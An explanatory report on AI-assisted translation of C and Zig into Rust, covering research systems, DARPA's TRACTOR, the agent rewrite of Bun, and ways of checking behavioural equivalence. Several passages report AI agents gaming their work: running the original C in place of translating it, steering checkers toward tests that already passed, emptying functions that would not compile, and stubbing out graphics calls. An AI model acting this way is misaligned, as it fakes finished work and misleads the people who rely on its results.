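A mistake in a function's interface, meaning the types it accepts and returns, causes errors in everything that calls it. Chen and colleagues' &INATOR chooses only these types and uses no language model. It reads the whole C program, turns Rust's ownership and borrowing rules into logical constraints, and has a solver find types that satisfy all of them. A solution always exists, because a program can put every pointer behind `Rc` and `RefCell`, so the solver looks for the one with the least overhead. For a C function that stores a number at the address `dst`, for example, it should choose `&mut i32`. With a plain `i32`, the caller wouldn't see the change, and a reference-counted type would work but do more than the function needs.

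To check the inferred interfaces, the researchers wrote the function bodies by hand for five CRUST-Bench programs of 69 to 346 lines. The interfaces worked for all five. For a red-black tree (a sorted data structure), the tool found types with less overhead than the ones the researchers had chosen.

But &INATOR needed about 18 minutes for the tree and seven hours for a 3,656-line program. It doesn't support function pointers or unions, among other things, so the team had to edit some of the programs first. Its guarantee also doesn't rule out memory leaks or panics over conflicting borrows in a program that uses the inferred types.

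Translators may not need this precision for small programs. Farrukh and colleagues' system, ORBIT, passed the tests on 22 of 24 programs both when it used CRUST-Bench's handwritten interfaces and when a model wrote them, with about 0.1% of lines unsafe or less. Solving the interfaces exactly would be easier to justify for large programs, but &INATOR is currently too slow for those.

### Translating whole interpreters

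Wang and colleagues used a system called Reboot on larger programs. They chose interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language, because these often handle hostile input. Interpreters are hard to translate one function at a time because a feature such as exception handling is spread across many functions.

Reboot's agents instead remove features from the C program until almost nothing is left. For example, they reduce the JavaScript interpreter mujs in 16 steps to a program that can only print text. The agents translate that small program into Rust, then add the features back in reverse order. Every stage is a complete program that the tests can run, and the agents can reorganise the code to suit Rust.

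Reboot used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate six interpreters of 6,332 to 23,271 lines. The results contain no unsafe blocks and pass all the tests the agents had. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost between $460 and $1,780. A person had to step in one to 11 times, for about five minutes each time, mostly to clarify the task.

The researchers also wrote new tests that the agents never saw, and the translations passed only 62% to 92% of them. When the agents translated mujs all at once, without removing features first, the result passed all 187 supplied tests but only 36% of the official JavaScript tests that the C version passes. The translation made with feature removal passed 84%. Passing the supplied tests is therefore weak evidence that a translation is faithful, including for ENCRUST and ORBIT.

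Some agents also cheated. In one attempt without feature removal, the translating agent ran the original C program instead of writing a new one. In another, the agent in charge told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed.

Reboot did well on security. The researchers put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs and translated it again. Fourteen disappeared, and four turned into milder failures, mostly crashes. The two that remained let an attacker crash the program through endless recursion, which Rust doesn't prevent. In five of the six interpreters, the typical test took 1.28 to 1.51 times as long in Rust as in C.

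### How the systems compare

| System | C programs | Compiled | Tests passed | Unsafe code left | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2Rust, as run by Farrukh and colleagues | 24, of 213 to 3,621 lines | 15 of 24 | 5 of 24 programs | 69.6% of lines | Not reported |
| ENCRUST | 15, of up to 106,123 lines | All, with about 96% of functions translated | All | 85,914 lines, 38% fewer than C2Rust | Test set-ups for eight libraries |
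| &INATOR | 5 checked, of 69 to 346 lines | Interfaces only | Not applicable | None in the handwritten versions | Editing the C, writing function bodies |
| ORBIT | 24, of 213 to 3,621 lines | All | 22 of 24 programs | About 0.1% of lines or less | None during translation |
| Reboot | 6, of 6,332 to 23,271 lines | All | All supplied tests, 62% to 92% of hidden ones | None | 1 to 11 short interventions |

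These figures come from different programs and models, and the line counts differ even for the same program. The Unix command `tail` has 14,423 lines in Sim and colleagues' count and 1,758 in Wang and colleagues', presumably because only the first includes shared library code. In translating `tail`, ENCRUST left 6,352 unsafe lines and Reboot left none. Reboot used a newer model and didn't start from C2Rust's output, either of which could explain the difference.

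Published systems also tend to do worse when other researchers run them. Wang and colleagues spent more than five days on a rival system, SmartC2Rust, and couldn't get it to translate a single interpreter. Another system, EvoC2Rust, produced nothing that compiled when Sim and colleagues ran it on seven Unix commands. Competitors have little reason to get the best results from each other's tools, but anyone trying to convert a real program would face the same trouble.

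All of these programs are small compared with a browser or an operating system. The largest practical case is Bun, a JavaScript runtime that AI agents rewrote in Rust.

Most of these systems use general-purpose models, but some researchers train models for the task. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on 16,639 C programs, each with a Rust translation and the reasoning steps between them.

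### DARPA's TRACTOR programme

TRACTOR pays several teams to build translators and has MIT Lincoln Laboratory test them all the same way. The long-term aim is full automation, but Okhravi and colleagues, who run the tests, write that human judgement is essential for now.

The teams combine program analysis with language models in different ways. Four universities share a $5 million award for tools that convert C "safely and verifiably" (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*). Their project, ForCLift, relies on verified lifting, in which a tool proposes a higher-level description of what a piece of code does, proves that the description matches the code, and generates the new program from the description. The proof covers every input, whereas the systems above rely on tests. Intel, which is also taking part, presents its open-source translator in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*.

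The laboratory judges a translation by whether it behaves like the original, how safe it is, how fast it runs, and whether it reads like normal Rust, roughly in that order of importance.

To test behaviour, the laboratory runs both programs on the same inputs and compares their output, return codes and changes to files. The teams see some of the C programs six months in advance and others not at all. The translation must match what the compiled C program does on the test machine, even where the C language leaves the behaviour undefined, but for now automatic scoring skips inputs known to trigger undefined behaviour. Okhravi and colleagues see no clearly best way to translate such code, but they consider silently changing what it does the most dangerous option.

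To measure safety, the laboratory counts the operations that require unsafe code. This is more precise than counting the lines inside unsafe blocks, but it can still mislead. A library that C programs will call needs some unsafe code to handle those calls, ideally a thin wrapper around a safe function. One team's translator produced both the wrapper and the safe function, but the wrapper repeated all the logic in unsafe code and never called the safe function.

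Style is the hardest to check automatically. The laboratory runs Rust's standard style checker, but a translator can switch off the warnings for a whole project, and some have. So reviewers also read the code and rate it from one to five on six aspects, such as error handling and project structure.

By September 2026, the laboratory had released two sets of test programs and three larger projects. Farrukh and colleagues report that in the laboratory's evaluation, six teams correctly translated an average of 82.2% of the 150 programs in the first set. The best team reached 98.7% and the worst 48.0%. Many of the programs are small and exercise particular features of C, so these scores don't show how well the tools would handle a large system.

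Farrukh and colleagues also ran ORBIT on 13 of the programs the teams had found hardest, and it got nine completely right. In one failure, C's `pow` function calculated powers with 64-bit numbers, but ORBIT replaced it with a Rust function that uses 32 bits, so some results were slightly off.

### What remains difficult

Macros are names that C replaces with other text before compilation. C2Rust translates the code after this replacement, so a named constant turns into a bare number, and code meant for other operating systems disappears. A language model can read the original macros and turn each one into a constant, a function or a Rust macro. But a large C program may have dozens of configurations, and a test run checks only one.

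Concurrency, where several parts of a program run at the same time, makes shared data harder to translate. The Rust compiler doesn't allow threads to share an `Rc`, so the translator has to use thread-safe types and locks. Locks can leave two threads waiting for each other forever. ENCRUST has to avoid locks for variables that a signal handler uses, because the handler can interrupt the program while the program holds the lock. Its agent replaced 227 of 363 global variables. Testing is also less useful for concurrent programs, since a timing error may appear only once in thousands of runs. &INATOR doesn't support programs with more than one thread.

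C++ adds features that have no direct Rust equivalent. A C++ class can inherit data and behaviour from another class, which Rust types can't do. Templates let a programmer write code once for many types. C++ checks much of that code only when the program uses it with a particular type, while Rust requires the programmer to state in advance what the types must support. C++ also runs code automatically when objects go out of scope. Rust has a similar mechanism, but a translator has to identify what that hidden code does.

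Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Req2Rust*, deal with this by having a model first list the behaviors of the C++ program that the new version must preserve. The model then designs a Rust program to match, and agents build and repair it. The team compared Req2Rust with Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same underlying model for both. On seven C++ projects of 5,012 to 14,702 lines, every translation compiled. Req2Rust passed 91.9% of the tests and Claude Code passed 69.5%. On five modules of the operating system OpenHarmony, the figures were 87.9% and 45.4%.

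Part of the gap comes from changed interfaces. On a messaging library, the plain agent passed only 3.3% of the tests because it had changed the functions that the tests call. That would break any program that depends on the library, but the low score doesn't mean that the translated library can't send messages. Compiling is also weak evidence that a translation is correct. When the researchers turned off the step that checks the Rust against the written requirements, all seven projects still compiled, but they passed only 28.1% of the tests.

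The plain agent's translations contained less unsafe code, 0.03% against 1.07% on the OpenHarmony modules. In the window manager, the agent avoided unsafe code by replacing many of the calls to the graphics system with variables of its own, so those parts of the translation no longer control any real windows.

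## What happened when AI agents rewrote Bun in Rust?

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, mostly on servers and developers' machines. It also installs packages, runs tests and bundles code for websites, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Until May 2026 its core was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, as in C. AI agents then translated all of it into Rust in 11 days.

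*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the fullest account. Jarred Sumner created Bun and directed the rewrite, and he isn't neutral. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it was buying Bun, Sumner now works there, and the agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. A successful rewrite is good advertising for that model. But Bun's code is public, so outsiders could check some of his claims, and several did.

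### The bugs behind the decision

Bun contains JavaScriptCore, the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser, which frees JavaScript objects with a garbage collector. Bun's Zig code freed its own memory by hand, and each side held pointers into the other's memory. The last Zig version, 1.3.14, fixed a long list of bugs, many of them from this mixture:

- Use after free, for example when a script reset a compression stream while another thread was still writing to it.
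- Out-of-bounds reads and writes, for example when a script changed a network socket's state while Bun was sending a batch of messages through it.
- A double free in the code that reads CSS style sheets.
- A race condition in which the garbage collector could read a message that another thread had only half changed.
- Memory leaks, where the program never frees a block. One encryption function lost about 6.5 KB on every call.

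Leaks don't break memory safety, but a server that leaks eventually runs out of memory. Several of the other bugs resemble the flaw in Microsoft's Edge browser, where a script ran during an operation and destroyed the data the operation was using.

The bugs kept appearing even though Bun's developers were already testing more than most projects do. They had modified the Zig compiler to support AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects bad memory accesses while a program runs, and they ran the whole test suite with it after every change. They also ran a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines continuously and had many tests for leaks. On Windows, they shipped a build that kept Zig's run-time safety checks.

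Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), blames Bun's developers, writing in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that poor code quality was the main problem. Sumner doesn't blame Zig either, and says that other Zig projects didn't have these bugs. He originally planned to adopt a strict house style, which reviewers would have had to enforce, with custom pointer types that track ownership. Kelley may well be right about the code, but poor code quality is also an argument for Rust, because its compiler enforces its rules on careless programmers too.

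### How the agents worked

Sumner decided to translate everything at once, because a gradual rewrite needs a lot of temporary code to connect the Zig and Rust parts. He also told the agents to keep Bun's architecture and to write Rust that looked like the Zig, so that people could compare old and new files side by side and his team would recognise the code afterwards. DARPA, by contrast, wants its programme to produce Rust as a skilled developer would write it.

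He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. According to Gergely in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, this produced a porting guide of about 600 lines. Under its rules, agents had to keep Bun's own system for scheduling work instead of using popular Rust libraries. If the borrow checker rejected their code, they had to rearrange it rather than use raw pointers to bypass its checks.

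Zig code doesn't specify who owns each piece of memory or how long it stays valid, and the guide didn't settle this either. Agents therefore went through every field of every data structure, traced how the program used it and proposed a Rust lifetime, the period during which a reference is valid. Two more agents reviewed each proposal, and the results went into a table that all later agents could read. &INATOR infers much the same information for C by solving constraints, whereas Bun's table relied on the models' judgement, and Sumner read it over.

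The next step was a trial on three of the 1,448 Zig files. One agent translated each file, two reviewed the result, and a fourth made the corrections. Most of the later work followed the same pattern. The reviewers did not see the first agent's reasoning, and their only task was to find reasons the code was wrong.

One bug they caught involved a pipe, a channel between two programs. The Rust code called a C library to close the pipe, which the library does a moment later. But the variable that owned the pipe went out of scope immediately, so Rust freed the pipe's memory before the library had finished with it. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled because the Rust compiler can't check what a C library does with a pointer. The fix leaves the pipe's memory for the library to free.

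The full run went wrong within two minutes because the agents shared one copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or erased everyone's unfinished changes. Sumner banned those commands and split the work among 64 agents, with 16 on each of four copies of the code. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

Sumner wanted to split the program into about 100 crates, Rust's units of compilation, so that it would compile faster. Crates can't depend on each other in a circle. After agents removed the circular dependencies, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents fixed crate by crate. Some emptied the functions that wouldn't compile instead of fixing them, and some wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem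 stopped within a few hours. He usually handled mistakes this way, by changing the agents' instructions and letting them redo the work.

After that, the agents worked through the tests, first on one machine and then on Bun's test servers, which cover macOS, Linux and Windows, each on two kinds of processor. The number of failing test files dropped from 972 to 23 in two days, and on 14 May the tests passed on all six platforms. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, a sensible precaution given how Reboot's agents had cheated, and merged the new code into Bun's main branch. Heise's *AI Porting* reports that nine days earlier he had written that there was a "very high chance" of throwing it all away.

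### Cost and results

The agents read 5.9 billion tokens (fragments of text) of new input and 72 billion tokens of cached input, which is much cheaper, and wrote 690 million. At Anthropic's list prices, this cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of the original Zig code. That figure excludes any costs after the merge, and Lockwood (2026) points out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that it doesn't seem to include the test servers. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, during which they couldn't have fixed bugs or added features.

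On Linux, the test suite has 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The agents didn't delete or skip any of them.

By July the Rust version had fixed 128 bugs that were still reproducible in version 1.3.14, from crashes to help text in the wrong colour. The clearest improvement was in memory leaks. In the old version, each call to Bun's bundler from inside a running program leaked about 3 MB, so 2,000 calls left the program using 6,745 MB. The Rust version levelled off at 609 MB. Zig programmers have to write the clean-up everywhere it is needed, including in rarely used error handling, whereas a Rust type can define its clean-up once and the compiler inserts it wherever a value of that type goes out of scope. Sumner's team had tried to fix the same leak in Zig but never felt sure enough of the result to merge it.

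The new Bun was also 2% to 5% faster in Sumner's benchmarks, whereas most of Reboot's interpreters became slower. Sumner attributes the speedup to a compiler feature that can optimise across the boundary between Rust and C++.

### Same code, different meaning

The rewrite also broke things that used to work, and the test suite didn't catch these regressions. Sumner had counted 19 by July, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

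One involved an assertion, a statement that something must be true at a certain point in the program. In simplified form, the two versions were:

```text
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == expected);
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

This line adds a file to a list and then checks the file's position in it. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates its argument, and therefore adds the file, in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` is a macro that the compiler removes from release builds, the optimised versions that users run. As a result, the Rust release builds no longer added the file or checked its position.

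Bun's development server uses that list to update a web page while a programmer edits its source. For some projects that use the React library, these updates broke in the release build but worked in the debug build, which developers use for testing.

Another regression came from a number. Bun keeps a list of long file names, with room for 8,192 names in the main part and more in up to 4,095 overflow blocks. In Zig, each block held 2,048 names. The agent that translated this code put in 64 as a stand-in, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, and nobody did. The limits were therefore:

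Zig: 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752 names

Rust: 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 names

Some real projects have more than 270,272. The agents had copied an old mistake from the Zig code, so when these projects used up the last block, the program tried to use one more block than its table had room for. Hardly anyone could have reached that point in the old version. If they had, Bun on Linux or macOS would have written past the end of the table, because Sumner's team had switched off Zig's bounds checks there for speed. In the Rust version, the bounds check stopped the program with a panic.

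The translation carried over a memory error, and Rust turned it into a crash. Zig's checked build would have done the same, as Sumner notes, so Bun could have had this particular protection without a rewrite.

Two smaller regressions had similar causes. A Zig function for reading text ignored a leftover byte at the end, while the Rust function that replaced it panicked. Rust also handles colour codes in printed text at a different point, so the package name oxfmt appeared as "oxfmtr".

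Sumner made the Rust resemble the Zig, which helped reviewers find missing or altered steps. This helped less with mistakes like the assertion, because the Zig and Rust lines match.

### Is the new Bun memory-safe?

A week after the merge, Bun (2026) published an AI-generated audit that found 13,365 unsafe blocks in the Rust code. About 9,300 could become safe code, and about 4,000 would have to stay unsafe. Many of those 4,000 call C or C++ code, which Bun can't avoid while it depends on JavaScriptCore and other libraries in those languages. The total comes from a simple text search that anyone can repeat. The split is less certain, because AI classifiers read the code for the four most common patterns and the audit estimates the rest.

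Critics had noticed the unsafe blocks before the audit came out. A blog post called *slopcoding at 90k github stars*, written the day after the merge, compares Bun with Deno, another JavaScript runtime with a Rust codebase. Deno has roughly 3,000 unsafe blocks in 450,000 lines, so Bun's density is about twice as high. The comparison favors Deno, though, because its developers keep the code that connects to their JavaScript engine in a separate package and write much of the runtime in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript.

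By Sumner's July count, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust, or 3.5%, were in unsafe blocks, which is close to Android's share. But Android's developers put small safe interfaces around their unsafe blocks, while Bun's agents copied their interfaces from Zig, which doesn't mark code as safe or unsafe.

A bug report published two days after the merge showed what can go wrong. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes the example, which in outline looks like this:

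```rust
let text: Box<[u8]> = Box::from(*b"notes.txt");
let path = PathString::init(&text);
drop(text);               // frees the memory
let name = path.slice();  // refers to freed memory
```

`PathString` is Bun's type for file paths. It stores the address of some text, but nothing in the type lets the compiler check that the text outlives it. The last line therefore produces a reference to freed memory, a use after free of the kind Rust is supposed to exclude. The compiler accepts all four lines, and none is in an unsafe block. The unsafe block is inside `slice`, which is unsound in Rust terms because it is declared safe for every caller but isn't.

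*Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) reports that the proposed repair was to mark `PathString::init` as unsafe. The function still does the same thing, but every caller now has to use an unsafe block and is responsible for keeping the text alive.

Unsound functions like this one worry memory-safety reviewers more than a high count of unsafe blocks does, because they can let ordinary-looking code cause a memory error anywhere without a compiler warning.

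Miri, the tool named in the bug report, runs Rust code and reports undefined behaviour when it happens. According to its documentation, Miri checks only the particular runs it executes and cannot prove that code is sound. Bun's developers have since added Miri to their automated tests for a growing part of the code.

Their answer to the critics is that a faithful translation has to come before the clean-up. Changing the design during the translation would have made it much harder to tell whether a failing test came from a translation mistake or from the new design. The audit's eight-step clean-up plan starts with the functions wrongly marked as safe and only then reduces the number of unsafe blocks. This order is reasonable, and C2Rust users work in much the same way. It is less reassuring for users if the program ships before the clean-up is done, and Sumner planned to do much of that work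 after the release. His July figure of about 13,000 uses of `unsafe` is hardly lower than the audit's, and Bun doesn't appear to have published a newer one. His account also omits the number of unsound functions that were left.

Piirainen argues in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the number of unsafe blocks suggests the rewrite failed to deliver memory safety, which was its purpose. Bun's memory safety is indeed not guaranteed. But the compiler now checks most of the program, whereas programmers had to get all 535,496 lines of the old version right themselves. Some of the original bugs also can't be fixed by changing the language alone. For example, a script can take away a buffer that Bun is about to send. The buffer belongs to JavaScriptCore, so the Rust compiler can't track it. Bun has to pin the buffer so that the engine can't take it away, but Rust makes the later release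 automatic.

### From merge to release

Anthropic began shipping the Rust version inside Claude Code, its programming agent, on 17 June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, searched his copy and found Bun's new version number and the names of 563 Rust source files. Sumner reports that startup was 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed" the change.

Everyone else waited longer for a stable release. In late July, Lockwood noted that Bun had gone 11 weeks without one and that open code changes from Bun's own bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. By mid-August, Piirainen had counted more than 5,000 open changes in total and noted several release dates that Sumner had announced and missed.

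Bun 1.4 came out on 20 August (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*), 14 weeks after the merge. By July, the developers had put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review, and fuzzers had run its parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes. Version 1.4 also contains many new features, so the port can't account for the whole delay. Still, anyone planning a similar project should allow months of work after the tests first pass.

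Bun says version 1.4.1 fixed 202 issues, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists another 166 fixes in October. These totals mix old bugs, new features and possible translation mistakes. The count of 19 regressions predates the general release, so the true number is probably higher.

### What made Bun a favourable case

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and run on Bun itself, so the same tests could run unchanged on both the Zig and Rust versions. Many projects test their internal functions with code in the same language as the program. In a rewrite, their developers would have to translate the tests as well, and a mistake in a translated test could hide a mistake in the program.

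The agents also had an expert in charge. Sumner had written the first version of Bun, starting with a line-by-line translation of another tool from Go into Zig, so he had done this kind of work before. He watched the agents for most of the 11 days and read much of the Rust next to the original. Gergely's conditions for repeating the feat include a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens (which Sumner's employer sells) without knowing how well it will work.

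## How can anyone tell that the new program behaves like the old one?

Bun's Rust version passed its whole test suite but still broke at least 19 things that used to work, by Sumner's count. Other kinds of checking are needed to find such faults before users do, and they require a definition of what must stay the same.

Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same effects on the outside world for every possible input. These effects normally include the output, the return code and any changes to files, as in the TRACTOR tests. Speed usually doesn't count, though it does for an encryption library whose running time could reveal the key.

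Exact equivalence is often the wrong aim. This C function finds the midpoint of two numbers:

```c
int mid(int lo, int hi) { return (lo + hi) / 2; }
```

A C function might average two 32-bit `int` values by adding them and dividing by two. If both are 1.5 billion, the sum is too large for an `int`, and C doesn't define the result. A typical compiled version returns −647,483,648. A literal Rust translation panics in a debug build and returns the same negative number in a release build. A translation that adds the numbers in 64 bits returns 1.5 billion, which is presumably what the programmer wanted. Nobody wants a translation to reproduce the negative result if the C program then uses it as an array index and reads memory far outside the array.

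A more useful aim is for the two programs to agree on every input for which C defines the behaviour. On all other inputs, the new program should stop safely or do something its developers chose and wrote down. Runtime Verification, a company that rewrote a Linux parser for video-device descriptors, marks and documents every place where its Rust differs from the C.

Developers also have to be careful when correcting old mistakes, because other software may rely on them. The maintainers of GIFLIB, a C library that has read GIF images since 1989, ask people not to redesign it because so many applications depend on it. Even a harmless-looking difference can create a vulnerability. If a virus scanner and an email program read the same ZIP archive differently, an attacker may be able to hide a file from the scanner. Researchers built *ZipDiff* to find such differences between ZIP parsers.

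A faithful translation keeps the old program's logic errors. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) found that some classes of vulnerability in C persist in the translated Rust.

### Compiling and existing tests

The weakest check is a successful build, which was the only one Intel used in one trial of its IDEAS translator. IDEAS gives a language model one function, data structure or global variable at a time, and a line at the top of each Rust file forbids unsafe code. The researchers used it on a command-line program built on libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git. They left out the existing tests to see how much repair the result would need.

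The model translated about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of Rust. This cost about $2,500, or roughly 55 cents for each of 4,600 pieces. The result compiled without unsafe blocks, and `git help` worked. But `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. The Rust code compared the addresses of two structures instead of their contents, so it always treated them as different. The model had also left several file operations as stubs, placeholders that compile but don't do the work.

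A developer and a coding agent repaired the program in eight hours of human time, for about $6.50 in model fees. The repaired program ran the official benchmark script without crashing, and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own repository. Intel reports an exact match only for that command, so other commands may still differ. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) reports that developers needed 4.5 hours on average to finish translations that had failed some tests.

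Existing tests show that the new program gives the right results in the cases they cover. People usually wrote them before the translation, so the translator's misunderstandings don't affect them, and they often check for bugs that users once hit. They work for programs of any size, as long as they can run on both versions. Stenberg describes the AI rewrites of curl as converting the C and then polishing the result until it passes curl's thousands of tests. The developer of one rewrite reports spending $8,600 on it.

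Tests miss behavior nobody thought to check, as Reboot's lower scores on hidden tests showed. They can also stop being an independent measure if the translator sees them. Intel showed each model its test failures on 80 small C projects from TRACTOR and let it try again. The number of projects that passed all their tests rose from 63 to 70 with GPT-5.4 and from 73 to 75 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the feedback apparently came from the same tests used for scoring, and some projects had only one test.

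### Tests written by a model

Many C libraries have patchy tests, or tests that are hard to run on a Rust version. A model can write new ones, but it may make the same mistake in a test as in the translation. For example, −7 % 3 is −1 in C but 2 in Python. A model that confuses the two may write Rust that returns 2 and a test that expects 2, and the test will pass.

If the expected answers in the tests come from running the original C program, the model chooses only the inputs, so misreading the code can't lead it to write a wrong expected answer. The model can still leave out inputs that matter. For example, it may forget negative numbers in both the translation and the tests.

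Intel kept test writing separate from translation. An agent using Claude Mythos Preview was given the C code of 68 small libraries, without any translation, and asked to write tests that took every branch without triggering undefined behaviour. The tests could use only the functions that other programs can call. On average, they reached 88% of the branches, at a median cost of $4.20 per library. In the two libraries with the lowest coverage, the agent was right to stop because those functions couldn't reach the remaining code.

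When the researchers used these tests as feedback for the translator, the results were as good as with tests written by experts, but none of the projects had more than 3,500 lines. The researchers say that translating a program with millions of lines would require a reliable way to divide it into parts.

For each C data structure, IDEAS asks the model in a single request for a Rust version, code to convert between the two, and a test that converts a C structure to Rust and back. Intel warns that the model may write converters that do nothing useful, or tests that always pass.

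### Differential fuzzing

Differential fuzzing feeds the same generated inputs to the old and new programs and looks for differences in their behavior. Nobody has to write expected answers, because the old program supplies them. Differential fuzzing can also find wrong output, whereas ordinary fuzzing mostly finds crashes.

Its weakness is rare inputs. Suppose a C program reads a 32-bit length from a file and makes this check:

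```c
if (len + 1 > limit) reject();
```

The Rust translation stores the length as a 64-bit number. The two programs agree on every length except the largest, 4,294,967,295. In C, adding one to that number wraps round to 0, so the program accepts the file. Rust gets 4,294,967,296 and rejects it. If a fuzzer picks lengths uniformly at random, its chance of finding the difference in N tries is

1 − (1 − 1/2³²)ᴺ ≈ N/2³²,

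where the approximation holds as long as N is much smaller than 2³². With 200 million tries, the chance is about 4.7%. An even chance takes about 3 billion.

Most modern fuzzers improve on these odds with coverage guidance. The fuzzer records which branches each input takes, keeps any input that reaches a new branch, and makes further inputs by changing the ones it has kept. Suppose a program checks a four-byte marker one byte at a time. Random guessing takes about 4.3 billion tries on average. A guided fuzzer needs about 256 tries to get the first byte right, keeps that input, and then works on the second. All four bytes take about 4 × 256, or 1,024, tries, plus any that change other parts of the file. If the program compares all four bytes at once, a partly correct guess reaches no new branch, so the fuzzer doesn't keep it. Some fuzzers therefore split such comparisons into single bytes,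 or copy the value the program compares against into the input.

Coverage guidance doesn't help with the length check, because the program never compares the length with 4,294,967,295, and the wrapped value takes the same branch as any short length. A real fuzzer would probably find this difference anyway, since fuzzers routinely try extreme values such as zero and the largest possible number. But if the programs differed only at 2,718,281,828, the fuzzer would have to hit that number by chance.

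A fuzzer can also reach a line of code without testing it thoroughly. Google (2024), reporting on AI-written fuzz tests, points out that the same line can behave differently under different settings. One of these tests found a new vulnerability in a function of the JSON library cJSON that a human-written test was already fuzzing. SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* describes a buffer overflow in Google's image library libwebp that attackers exploited even though Google had fuzzed the library extensively.

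How well random input works also depends on its format. A decoder will often at least begin to read a randomly changed image file, but a compiler rejects most random text at once. *Fuzzing The Gleam Compiler* (2026) explains how a fuzzer can generate valid programs instead. Gleam compiles to both Erlang and JavaScript, so testers can also run both versions of each generated program and check whether they agree.

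AI models can look for differences by reading the code. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared a fuzzer with a language-model system on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. In six months, the model found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer 37, with a 25% overlap. Further experiments put the overlap nearer 60%, but many flaws could still be found by only one of them. The study looked at vulnerabilities in a single program, but each method would probably also catch differences between two programs that the other misses. A model that reads both length checks, for example, may notice the wraparound without having to guess the number.

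### Google's replacement of giflib

Google used differential fuzzing when it rewrote giflib, whose C version was still producing memory errors. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-23868 giflib* (2026) records a double free reported in March. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes the rewrite, and a Taiwanese news report, *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026), gives the figures.

Two engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, gave Google's Gemini model about 3,000 lines of C and asked it to rewrite them in Rust. They kept the library's symbols, the names by which other code finds its functions, so that existing C programs could still use it. People had to correct the first version, mainly the ownership and lifetimes of pointers and the code at the foreign-function boundary. Differential tests then showed where the two versions still behaved differently, and Gemini fixed those differences in rounds.

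The tests decoded more than 30 million real GIF files to check that both versions produced identical images. If those files were a random sample of the GIFs that Google handles, and both versions decoded every one identically, then with 95% confidence they would decode fewer than one in 10 million such files differently. This is weak evidence about files built by an attacker, who would search for the rare file that the two versions decode differently.

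The engineers also fuzzed both versions for six days, with 200 million runs, and found two faults in the original C. One was an edge case in the image decompression code, and the other was an out-of-bounds write that an earlier patch had introduced. Outside researchers later reported the second fault, now CVE-2026-26740, but Google had already moved its production systems to the Rust version.

A fuzzer can show that two programs behave differently, but someone still has to decide which one is right. An automatic repair loop that always treats the C program as correct would try to reproduce its bugs, and in this case one of them was a memory error.

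The Rust version reportedly runs about as fast as the C. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) also says that performance held up, and that the translation needed continuing human oversight. Google then removed the sandboxes that had isolated image decoding from the rest of the system, which made the slowest requests faster. But the sandboxes also limited the damage from mistakes in unsafe code, so removing them is safe only if the unsafe code at the boundary with C is sound.

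A GIF decoder is close to ideal for this method. It turns a file into an image, with no network, clock or other threads to make two runs differ, and there are millions of real files to test it on. A database server would be much harder to test this way, because its responses depend on what it has done before and on the order requests arrive in.

### Searching for differences with a solver

Symbolic equivalence checking covers many inputs at once. A tool treats the input as an unknown, turns both programs into formulas, and asks a solver for a value that makes the results differ. For the length check, it looks for a number from 0 to 2³² − 1 that satisfies both

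(len + 1) mod 2³² ≤ limit and len + 1 > limit.

The first condition means that the C program accepts the file, and the second means that the Rust program rejects it. The solver returns a length of 4,294,967,295 almost at once. If it had reported that no solution exists, that would have shown that the two programs agree for all 4.3 billion lengths.

Loops are harder because the tool may be unable to determine how many times they run. Bounded checking covers only runs up to a set limit. For the `fill` function, which sets every element of an array to the same value, a tool might prove that the C and Rust versions agree on every array of up to eight elements, whatever the contents. It would miss a difference that first appears with nine elements.

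The method is practical for single functions and small groups of them. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches has 2³⁰ possible paths, or about a billion. Tools can combine many of these paths, but the formulas still become too hard to solve as programs grow. Someone also has to define which inputs to the two programs correspond. A C function may take a pointer and a length where the Rust function takes a slice, so the tool needs a rule for when the two represent the same array.

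### Proving equivalence once for a whole kind of translation

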